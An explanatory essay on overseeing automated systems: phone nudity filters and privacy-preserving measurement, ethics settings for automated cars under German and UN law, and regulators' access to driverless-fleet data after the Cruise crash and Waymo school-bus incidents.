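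This is some evidence for the warning by opponents of Apple's earlier plan that a scanner built for one purpose invites demands for others. After about two months, politicians asked for a filter on everyone's phone. But they wanted to block material that is already illegal for everyone, which is very different from blocking political speech.

Apple and Google have said little about the principle. Both gave Bloomberg cooperative statements, which appear in The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026). Apple said it had shown officials its plans to strengthen Communication Safety, and Google said it was "pleased to have made progress". Neither endorsed a legal duty. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called protecting children a "noble goal" but objected to what it saw as digital ID checks and surveillance software.

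Nobody receives the results of the present filters, so "surveillance" describes them poorly. The ID checks are a better reason to worry. According to Apple's *If you're asked to confirm that you're an adult*, the company may first check information it already has, such as the age of the account or whether it has a credit card on file. Otherwise the user can add a credit card, but not a debit card, or scan an identity document. Apple and its service providers use the image of the document and delete it after a short period.

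Someone with an old account and a credit card gives up almost no privacy this way. Someone with neither must give a company a copy of an identity document to switch off the filter, even though the filter's main attraction is that it sends nothing to a company. They can refuse and keep using the phone, but the filter stays on, which today means blurred pictures and warnings. Under the September principles, an adult who refused couldn't take a nude photo of themselves with their own camera, even one they never meant to send.

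Blocking also makes errors more serious. If a phone wrongly blurs a harmless picture today, a 15-year-old can open it. Under the planned law she couldn't, because removing the block would require an age check that she would fail. Blocking could also have bad results when the classifier makes no error. A teenager who photographs a rash for a doctor may well need to show some nudity, and a phone that follows the rule perfectly would stop her. None of the three principles provides for an appeal.

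### How often the filters are wrong

Neither Apple nor Google gives an error rate in its documentation, and Nandy's statement to Parliament cites no test of their filters. The Home Office pointed to HarmBlock, a product from the British firm SafeToNet, as proof that blocking is achievable, and quoted the firm's chairman calling it "a proven example". That is a seller's assurance rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show how Apple's or Google's models would perform in a camera, where they would have to classify a scene before the picture exists.

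Even a filter with good test results can produce mostly false alarms if nude pictures are rare. Suppose a child receives 1,000 pictures, two of them nude. If the filter catches 95% of nude pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag on average about two nude pictures and ten harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a regulator would need the real ones to decide whether blocking is reasonable.

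An independent laboratory could get some of them by buying phones and testing them with pictures of adults. But it couldn't lawfully collect nude photos that children take of themselves, which are the pictures that matter most to the British plan.

### Counting flags without collecting records

Randomised response is a way to learn how often a fleet of phones flags pictures without finding out what any one phone did. Each phone mixes chance into a yes-or-no answer, so a single answer reveals little but the average over many answers is informative. Survey researchers devised the method for questions people are embarrassed to answer.

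Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of children's phones flagged at least one picture last week. Each phone flips a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the truth. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of what happened. If r is the true share of phones with a flag, the expected share of "yes" reports is:

p = 0.5r + 0.25

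The 0.25 comes from the phones that answer at random, half of which say "yes". If 27% of phones report a flag, the estimate is:

r = (0.27 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 4%

With 10,000 phones, this means about 400 flagged something and 9,600 didn't. About 300 of the 400 will report "yes", and so will about 2,400 of the 9,600. Only one "yes" in nine comes from a phone that flagged something, so a parent, a hacker or a police officer who sees a "yes" can't conclude much from it.

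The price is precision. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is:

√(0.27 × 0.73 / n) / 0.5

For n = 10,000 phones, the standard error is about 0.89 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.3% to 5.7%. For one million phones, it is about 0.09 points, and the interval runs from about 3.8% to 4.2%. If the phones sent their true answers, the standard error for 10,000 would be about 0.2 points. Randomised response therefore needs about 20 times as many phones for the same precision. That would be a serious problem for a paper survey but probably isn't for Apple or Google.

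If phones also report their software version, the regulator can check whether some versions behave differently. Suppose 4% of phones on the new version flag something, against 2% on the old one. With 10,000 phones on each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With a million on each, it is about 0.12 points, and the gap is certainly real. The gap might still come from differences between users rather than software, for example if younger children tend to inherit older phones.

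The protection weakens if a phone reports on the same question repeatedly, flipping new coins each time. Over a year of weekly reports, a phone that flagged something every week would report "yes" about 39 times, and a phone that never did would report it about 13 times. Anyone who could link the reports would soon be able to tell the two phones apart. The simplest remedy is to sample new phones each time, so that each phone reports only once. The estimate would also be biased if the families who agree to take part differ from those who refuse, and sampling more phones would not correct this.

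More fundamentally, the method measures how often the filter flags images but can't show whether any flag was right. The 4% might all be nude pictures or all be harmless holiday photos. A sudden fall in the rate might mean that children are receiving fewer nude pictures, or that an update has made the filter miss more of them.

Phones could display a second question to measure false alarms. A parent who has just uncovered a blurred picture knows whether the blur was a mistake and could enter that answer, which the phone would randomise too. Misses are much harder to measure, because the phone can't detect its own misses. A child could press a button to report a nude picture that the phone didn't blur, but many children wouldn't, especially those who wanted to see it.

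Even randomised reports would conflict with what the companies currently promise. Apple says that "no indication of the detection of nudity leaves the device", and a randomised report still gives a faint indication. Such reports would also conflict with the British government's position. In June the Home Office insisted that companies introduce blocking without "collecting any data", although in the same announcement the head of Welsh Women's Aid asked for monitoring and effective sanctions. If ministers hold to the literal wording, a regulator could still test phones bought in a shop and look for effects in other data, such as reports to Report Remove, an IWF service where children can report images of themselves. It received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025. A fall after the law took effect would be encouraging, although the number also depends on how many children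 know the service exists.

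## Automated cars: an ethics setting for each owner or one for all

A phone can keep a picture blurred until a parent has time to look at it, but an automated car about to hit someone has only a fraction of a second, so its on-board computer has to judge alone. People can still choose in advance the car's ethics setting, which is a rule for how it distributes unavoidable risk among the people in and around it.

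*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) uses three standard cases in which the car can stay on course or swerve, and someone dies either way.

- Case A: staying on course kills several pedestrians, and swerving kills one passer-by.
- Case B: staying on course kills one pedestrian, and swerving kills the car's passenger.
- Case C: staying on course kills several pedestrians, and swerving kills the car's passenger.

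The owner could choose the setting, the state could impose one on every car, or the maker could leave it out.

### Three answers

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want the state to impose a mandatory setting. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes their maxim for it: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" In case C, a car that follows this maxim kills its own passenger. Gogoll and Müller think passengers should want the rule out of self-interest rather than heroism, because it makes them safer too.

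Contissa and colleagues explore a personal setting, which they picture as a knob with three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passenger to save others. In impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. In egoistic mode it always saves its passenger. A mother could turn the knob to egoistic when her child is in the car and turn it back afterwards.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He expects most personal settings to be selfish, and cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. He objects to a mandatory setting mainly because it treats the person it sacrifices merely as a means, which Kant forbade to everyone, including the state. He therefore wants cars without any rule for choosing one life over another. He accepts that a mandatory setting would reduce deaths the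 most, but expects his own option to come second, ahead of personal settings.

Bracanović doesn't describe what such a car would do in the three cases, but it must respond somehow. If it brakes and stays in its lane, the people in the lane bear the risk, and the maker has decided this for every customer. Leaving out the setting is therefore more like a mandatory setting than it sounds, except that the maker chooses the rule, perhaps without ever thinking of it as a moral one.

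### Why each owner would choose self-protection

Gogoll and Müller base their argument for state regulation on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all are selfish than if all cooperate.

Suppose Anna and Ben each own an automated car, and their cars may meet in an emergency. The numbers are invented and represent units of risk.

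| | Ben's car minimises total harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car minimises total harm | Anna 2, Ben 2 | Anna 4, Ben 1 |
| Anna's car protects Anna | Anna 1, Ben 4 | Anna 3, Ben 3 |

Anna doesn't know how Ben has set his car. If his car minimises harm, her risk is 2 with the same setting and 1 with self-protection. If his car protects him, her risk is 4 if she chooses to minimise harm and 3 if she chooses self-protection. Self-protection lowers her risk by 1 either way, so she chooses it. Ben reasons the same way, and each of them faces a risk of 3. A common rule that made both cars minimise harm would reduce each person's risk to 2.

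Selfish choices increase the total risk because each one lowers its owner's risk by 1 and raises the other person's by 2. The total risk is 4 if neither car protects its owner, 5 if one does and 6 if both do.

Anna and Ben could promise each other to minimise harm, but neither can see the other's setting from the road, and each gains by secretly changing it. Good intentions may not last either. If a share s of the other cars protect their occupants, an owner whose car minimises harm bears on average:

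2(1 − s) + 4s = 2 + 2s

Once more than half of the others are selfish, this is above 3, so she is worse off than if everyone were selfish. Gogoll and Müller expect owners like her to notice that others are taking advantage of them and switch to the selfish setting. They conclude that the state has to step in, and that the easiest way is an industry standard that binds carmakers.

Letting carmakers choose would probably produce the same selfish result. Bracanović quotes an example from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, in which two companies sell cars that prevent 80% of road deaths. The remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians with one company's cars, while the other's kill nine pedestrians for every passenger. Bonnefon and his colleagues expect customers to flock to the second company.

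### How often lives conflict

The table doesn't show how often Anna's and Ben's cars will meet in this way. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that crash avoidance won't be enough, because some accidents are physically unavoidable and slamming on the brakes can be too dangerous. This is a good reason to expect some conflicts, but it doesn't establish whether they will be common. Neither Bracanović nor Contissa and colleagues give a rate.

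Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, is sceptical of the whole exercise because he thinks idealised dilemmas distort the public's idea of what automated cars can do, since a car that drives itself well in one environment may fail in another. He wants cars to brake rather than swerve by default in a crash.

The frequency matters because an unpopular rule could cause more deaths than it prevents. In surveys that Bonnefon and his colleagues ran in June 2015, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers, and most seemed to oppose a law requiring the first kind. Contissa and colleagues warn that many people might refuse to use automated cars under such a law.

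Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and automated cars would kill only 20 if everyone used them. Under the common rule, 2 of those 20 die in true conflicts. If every car protected its occupants instead, 3 would die in conflicts, the same ratio as in Anna and Ben's table. The common rule therefore saves one life a year. But each 1% of drivers who refuse to switch adds 0.8 deaths a year, so the rule causes more deaths than it prevents if it makes more than 1.25% of drivers refuse. If half of the 20 deaths came from conflicts, that limit would be about 6%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that while most people still drive themselves, getting them to accept automated cars may well matter more than the crash rule.

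Smaller conflicts are common, though. When a car overtakes a cyclist, the gap it leaves divides a small risk among the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming traffic. Krügel, of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, argues that automated cars distribute risk in ordinary traffic whether or not anyone has made the distribution explicit, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the problem. These everyday risks are a better reason to care about ethics settings than the three fatal cases, because a slightly wrong gap repeated over millions of journeys could hurt more people than a few emergencies.

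### Whether the payoffs have this shape

Krügel also reports a representative survey in Germany that used interactive pictures of traffic situations. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Such willingness could remove the dilemma. Protecting herself lowers Anna's risk by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, so if she cares about Ben's risk more than half as much as her own, she will prefer to minimise harm whatever Ben does.

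The survey doesn't contradict the poll about sacrificing a child, because people may accept a slightly higher risk and still refuse certain death. But the survey measured what people prefer when shown pictures, and they may be more selfish when they buy a car for their family.

A second problem is that the table treats everyone alike. Someone who always drives alone may do badly under the common rule. Whenever her car meets a family of four and only one car's occupants can survive, a rule that minimises deaths saves the family. Her risk could be higher than the 3 she would bear if everyone were selfish. A pedestrian has no setting of his own, so other people's self-protection can only harm him. The common rule may therefore lower the average risk without making each person safer. Hölzer makes the related point that a fall in total crashes can hide a shift of risk from people in cars to people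 outside them.

### Whether one rule respects disagreement

Even if the rule made each person safer, some people would think it wrong. Bracanović argues that a vote can't settle the matter, because a majority can be mistaken about whether it is right to sacrifice someone.

He also tries to show that utilitarians should reject the mandatory setting. He compares it to a hospital that kills a healthy visitor and gives his organs to five dying patients. Most utilitarians oppose this because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting would make people afraid of roads, which almost everyone uses daily.

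The comparison is weak because the visitor was in no danger until the doctors picked him, whereas people in traffic already endanger each other, and the rule is supposed to reduce that danger. Bracanović considers a similar objection, that today's crashes don't cause general terror and that a rule that made them rarer might reassure people. He replies that people may care less about the statistics than about making their own life-or-death decisions and protecting their families. That may be true, but it supports a personal setting rather than no setting at all.

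His argument is stronger when he says that how we save lives matters, as well as how many we save. He even overstates how many lives would be lost under his position. He supposes that cars without settings would prevent 80% of road deaths and settings would prevent the other 20%, but no setting could do that, because in a true conflict someone dies whichever way the car goes.

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, proposes a compromise in which the law mandates default settings that users can adjust within limits. This seems more promising than either extreme if the limits rule out the most selfish choices.

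### How the knob would work in law

Replacing the knob's three modes with a continuous scale helps show where such limits might lie. Contissa and colleagues give the passenger's life a weight of x and another person's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability that the person dies and takes the course with the lower result.

Suppose the passenger sets x to 0.6. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian:

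Swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

Staying on course: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although an impartial car still would. At a setting of 0.95, the car would stay on course even if that were certain to kill the pedestrian and swerving carried only a 10% risk to its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

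Anna and Ben's table suggests a rough but sensible limit. In her car's calculation, protecting Anna gains x × 1 and loses (1 − x) × 2, so the car does it only if x is above two-thirds. A knob that stopped just below two-thirds would keep both cars at the better outcome and still let Anna value her own life almost twice as highly as Ben's. The limit would be different with other payoffs.

The law would treat a passenger who sets a knob differently from both a human driver and a maker who programs the car. Their treatment depends largely on necessity, a defence for people who break the law to escape a serious danger. It applies only if they did not cause the danger, had no other way to avoid it, and acted in proportion to it. The table shows how Contissa and colleagues expect the law to treat a decision to stay on course.

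| Case | Human driver | Maker who programs the car | Passenger with a knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: several pedestrians or one passer-by | Probably no punishment, because the law may treat letting people die differently from killing | Doubtful, because the maker has deliberately chosen more deaths | The knob is irrelevant, and the car should minimise deaths |
| B: one pedestrian or the passenger | Necessity | Depends on whether necessity covers someone who is not in danger | Necessity may excuse egoistic mode |
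| C: several pedestrians or the passenger | Necessity | No justification in any country | Necessity may excuse egoistic mode |

The knob would thus move much of the responsibility from the maker to the passenger. Even if she escaped punishment, she might have to pay damages to the pedestrian's family. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. The maker would also be liable if the knob allowed an illegal setting.

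Contissa and colleagues say a passenger with a knob can't rely on the difference between killing and letting die, because she chose the setting in advance. But choosing in advance also leaves a gap in the necessity defence, which requires a present danger, and she was in none when she set the knob in her driveway. They answer that she foresaw the danger and that her own life is at stake when it comes. A court might or might not accept this. It would also need to know how the knob was set at the moment of the crash, so the car would have to record the setting.

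### What the German commission said

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission on the ethics of automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out twenty rules.

The commission's first demand was that engineers design cars so that dilemmas don't arise. If harm is still unavoidable, rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission warned in rule 8 that nobody can standardise a choice between one human life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. A court can judge a particular driver's choice in hindsight, given what the driver faced, but the commission didn't think programmers could readily turn such judgements into general rules.

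Rule 9 forbids distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule, but the parties who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

The commission's explanation shows why these statements are hard to reconcile. It compared harm-minimising programs to compulsory vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be harmed, a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including the eventual victims'. This is close to Gogoll and Müller's argument. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Where several people are already in danger, it considered it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but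 its members couldn't agree on every point and asked for more research. A programmer could learn from this that a car should hit a fence rather than a child, but not what it should do in case A.

The passenger's position is also uncertain. The commission wrote that nobody may oblige him to sacrifice himself, but under rule 9 he can't save himself by sacrificing uninvolved people. The commission was uneasy about a full mandatory setting because it feared that a state which prescribed the "correct" ethical choice would be paternalistic. However, its rules would exclude the knob's egoistic mode in many cases.

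Rule 13 deals with central control of all motor vehicles, like that of trains and aircraft. The commission said it was too early to tell whether this would be possible and expedient. It objected conditionally, calling complete connection and central control "ethically questionable if, and to the extent that," they can't safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of vehicle control. Elsewhere, however, it wrote that gains in safety and convenience could not justify losing the freedom to travel unobserved.

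The German ethics commission on automated driving was much more supportive of central learning. It wanted an independent public agency to process the lessons of accidents (rule 8), and it advised handing relevant scenarios to a neutral body that would develop common standards (rule 18). Each car could then make its own decisions on the road, while a public body compared what had happened and improved the rules.

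### What German law adopted

Germany passed its Act on Autonomous Driving in July 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes it as the first comprehensive national law on autonomous driving, and in 2026 the Bundestag's research service still called Germany a pioneer in the field. The act covers cars that operate without a driver within a defined area. Each car needs an accident-avoidance system that aims to reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

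The act neither includes the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor requires cars to save the greater number. Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the act follows the commission on this point, but they want lawmakers to say so clearly. They also ask whether crossing the road illegally counts as a personal characteristic, since a car might have to choose between a jaywalker and someone who obeys the law. They don't want companies to settle such questions, but until lawmakers or courts do, programmers will have to build some answer into the software.

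The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's regulation on approving and operating such cars, went further on the passenger's position. Parliament last amended it in May 2026. The version issued in 2022 applies when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people, and it forbids the car to put those people's protection below that of its occupants. A maker could hardly offer an egoistic mode under this rule.

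The act also requires a human supervisor, called the technical oversight, who can switch off the car remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly and could hardly intervene in a fraction of a second, so the car itself makes the crash decision. If the supervisor initiates a manoeuvre that would endanger other road users, the car must be able to counteract it. If it has a technical fault, the car must stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

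Kriebitz and colleagues expect the act to apply mainly to public and corporate vehicles, partly because they are expensive to maintain. This changes the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that owned both Anna's car and Ben's would add up their risks and prefer a total of 4 to 6. It would have a reason to minimise harm between its own cars even without a law, but not when one of them met a pedestrian or a competitor's car.

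## Driverless fleets: who sees what the car decided

A company that owns a fleet of driverless cars can collect recordings from all of them and change their software without asking anyone. That should make the fleet easier to oversee than millions of phones whose owners choose when to update. But the company sees the recordings first, and a regulator usually sees only what the company sends. Two American fleets, Cruise (mostly owned by General Motors) and Waymo (a sister company of Google), show what can go wrong.

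### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal near Market Street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for a moment, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table uses Exponent's timings, counted from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

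| Seconds | What happened | What the car's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman | Both are on track to stay out of the car's lane |
| −0.8 | She lands in the car's lane | An unknown object, tracked only now and then |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right | Something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | A collision on the car's side |
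| 1.78 | The car comes to a brief stop | This is not an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves again, reaching 7.7 mph | It is pulling over |
| 5.8 | The car begins its final stop | The wheel-speed readings disagree |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

The software's crucial error was to classify the collision as a side impact. It worked out where the car had been hit from its last tracking data before the impact. The laser sensors supplying that data detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

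Cruise's software ranked collisions by how badly they were likely to injure someone. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but only to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. This rule has some logic, because a car stopped in moving traffic can cause another crash. But it means Cruise's engineers made an ethical decision in advance about when a car may keep driving after hitting someone.

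A second error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for a better place.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. It finally stopped the car because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a malfunction.

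Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

### Who saw the recording

The car held most of the evidence. The police could have impounded it, but they let Cruise take it away in return for a 14-second clip, which didn't show the dragging. Cruise began copying the car's data at 1:30 a.m. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14, but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the data. An engineering director had already worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and posted this in the company's emergency chat at 3:45.

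More than 100 Cruise employees had this information before the company met city, state and federal officials later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the long video in these meetings but didn't mention the dragging. They expected officials to watch the video and ask questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

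California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish which video the department had seen.

By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had its own copy of the full video. Companies must send NHTSA a written report within a day of learning of a serious crash and update it on the tenth day. The report is meant to cover what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise handed over the video on 3 October, then left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

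Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay $1.5 million to settle the matter. The omission mattered even though the regulator already had the video, because an official who handles many crash reports relies on the descriptions to know which videos need a closer look. A description can also include what engineers have learned from data that no camera shows. California's utilities commission, which also regulates passenger services, fined Cruise another $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

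The public got less information than regulators did. Cruise showed reporters a clip that ended just before its own car hit the woman, and it didn't correct its account after learning what happened next.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, also points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The report's timeline is more reliable because it rests largely on messages and computer logs from the time. Outsiders depend on it heavily. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, worked from the investigation Cruise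 had commissioned when he examined the crash and its aftermath.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Outsiders held the records that revealed how Waymo's driverless cars behaved around school buses. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one of the cars going around a school bus that was letting children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them while their red lights are flashing. The school district wrote to Waymo in November that the cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by its cars since the start of the school year. Five of them had happened that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving or leaving, and Waymo declined.

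In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in just over 3,000 cars, which it had already updated in November. The district reported further passes after that. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, opened its own investigation.

Waymo's cars must have filmed these buses too, since they use cameras and lasers to drive. But if the software wrongly judges that it may pass a bus, nothing prompts it to flag the moment as a mistake. The phone filters have the same problem with a nude picture they fail to recognise. To catch such mistakes, someone has to compare the car's behaviour with an independent observation, which the bus cameras supplied in Austin.

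The bus cameras have limits too. They cover only one city's buses, and the count of 19 passes doesn't include the times Waymo's cars stopped correctly. The passes were enough to show that the cars had a fault and that the first correction hadn't removed it, but not to compare Waymo with human drivers.

### One fault in every car

Two cars with the same software version, map and sensor readings should respond alike, so a regulator who tests one car learns a good deal about the rest of the fleet. For the same reason, a fault in one car is usually present in all of them. When a tired driver misjudges a collision, other drivers don't become more likely to do the same, but every Cruise car with that software could have mistaken a person in front of it for a person at its side.

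How much harm this does depends on the size of the fleet and the speed of the correction. Cruise said the San Francisco crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Suppose such a situation arises once every five million miles, which is a very rough guess from a single event, and that each car drives 100 miles a day. The number of repeats to expect before the correction is:

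cars × 100 × days until the correction / 5,000,000

With 950 cars and a correction after 30 days, this gives about 0.6. With 100,000 cars, it gives 60, or two a day. A month's delay is tolerable in a small trial but not in a large fleet, so a large operator may have to take its cars off the road while engineers look for the cause.

Cruise stopped its cars nationwide. A month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of them to update the software, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Under American law, a software update that fixes a safety defect counts as a recall, even if the company sends it to the cars wirelessly (an "over-the-air" update). An operator that owns its cars can also keep each one parked until it confirms the new version, whereas Apple can't keep a child's old iPhone out of use until it is updated.

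An update that reaches every car may still fail to fix the problem, as happened in Austin, where the passes continued after the November update. It may also fix only part of the problem. A better collision detector, for example, wouldn't correct a wrongly labelled lane in the map, and other streets might have the same error. An update can also put a new fault into every car overnight. Operators can limit that risk by trying the update on a few cars first, but for a while the fleet then runs two versions, which treat some people differently.

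Under its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise had to report to the agency every 90 days for two years on important software updates and on its cars' known traffic violations, including those that Cruise observed but police did not ticket. A similar duty to report violations would have required Waymo to report the times its cars passed school buses, but only those it recognised as violations. The reports on updates gave NHTSA a history of the software but no power to block changes, and an update could run on every car for nearly three months before NHTSA read about it.

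### What the UN adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. NHTSA had mostly learned about Cruise from reports on individual crashes, but the UN rules also require a maker to explain beforehand why its cars are safe and to keep checking that explanation against what happens on the road.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft that experts approved in January, describes the main duties. The maker must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for managing safety from development through use on the road, and internal and external auditors must check it periodically. An auditor at Cruise could have asked why a crash video could sit unnoticed for four hours, and about the emergency playbook, which one employee said the company abandoned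 that night because it was "too manually intensive".

The maker must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. For Cruise, one claim might have been that a car never makes an injury worse by moving after a collision. That claim depends on the software knowing where the injured person is, so an assessor could ask for tests with someone under the car or partly hidden from the sensors. The assessor might not think of this either, but she can at least challenge an assumption that is written down.

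According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the car must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". By Exponent's account, the Cruise car might have met this standard when it hit the woman but clearly failed it when it drove on. Sidley notes that the draft rules set no numerical performance targets. They require a car that can't avoid a collision to try to make it less severe, but they don't settle how to weigh one person's injuries against another's, which is the question behind ethics settings.

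The last duty is in-service monitoring and reporting. The maker must monitor its cars in use, investigate events that matter for safety, report them to the authorities, and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. When it corrects one car's behaviour, it therefore has a duty towards the rest of the fleet too. The weakness, as in San Francisco, is that the maker investigates first and writes the report. If it overlooks an event or describes only half of it, the authority may never know to ask about the rest.

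On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. That would be a sensible addition to the rules, because the same fault can quickly recur many times in a large fleet.

### Whom the rules bind

The forum adopted the same technical requirements in two forms because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves a type of car before it goes on sale and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own cars.

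Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 and bind every member except those that have objected or said they won't apply it yet.

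The global regulation passed with the votes of Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, hosts the forum. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. A vote in favour doesn't change a country's law, because each government decides through its own procedures whether and how to adopt the rules. UNECE reports that China has told the other members its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

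Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. So neither instrument would have bound Cruise in San Francisco, or would bind Waymo in Austin today. American regulators and manufacturers may still use the rules as a benchmark.

### What the recorder keeps

Each car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records how the driving system behaves. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard for similar devices, explains that they are needed because the driving system may be the only source of information about a crash when there is no human driver.

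UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, which the drafters worked into an annex of the new rules, describes two kinds of record. The first is a timestamped list of events, such as when someone switches the system on or off, or when the car leaves the conditions the system is designed for or falls back on a safe stop. The second is a more detailed series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the car's motion and sensor data. According to UNECE, experts also made camera images mandatory in May 2026, from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after.

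If first contact had been the trigger in San Francisco, the images would have shown the car setting off again after 1.83 seconds but missed the last 1.8 seconds before it finally stopped. If a car illegally passed a school bus without a collision, the detailed record would never start unless some other trigger applied, so the bus cameras would still be needed.

The rules are less settled on who may read the record. Sidley says that the data must be retrievable through an electronic interface, in a standard format, with protection against unauthorised access and tampering. The maker must also supply the information needed to interpret it. TRL, a British transport research company, expected in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that the UN rules would let "authorised parties" retrieve the data securely. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May the drafters were still planning separate guidance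 on access, and that their forum had earlier agreed that settling liability is a possible use of the data but not its main purpose. Whether an injured pedestrian can see the record will probably depend on her country's law.

Camera images make privacy harder to protect. An ordinary crash recorder under the older UN Regulation 160, in the version on EUR-Lex, leaves out the car's identity, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. The new recorder has to record times to be useful, and its images may show the faces of people who never chose to be near a driverless car. TRL lists the protection of personal and sensitive information among the expected requirements. Limiting the images to 14 seconds around a trigger also helps, because the car doesn't have to keep footage of every street it drives down.

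### Whether the record would explain the choice

The San Francisco crash is a useful test of the recorder because Exponent has already worked out what went wrong. In the answers below, we assume that the recorder keeps only the kinds of data UNECE describes.

| Question about the crash | Would the recorded data answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was the automated system driving? | Yes |
| Did the car move after the first stop? | Yes |
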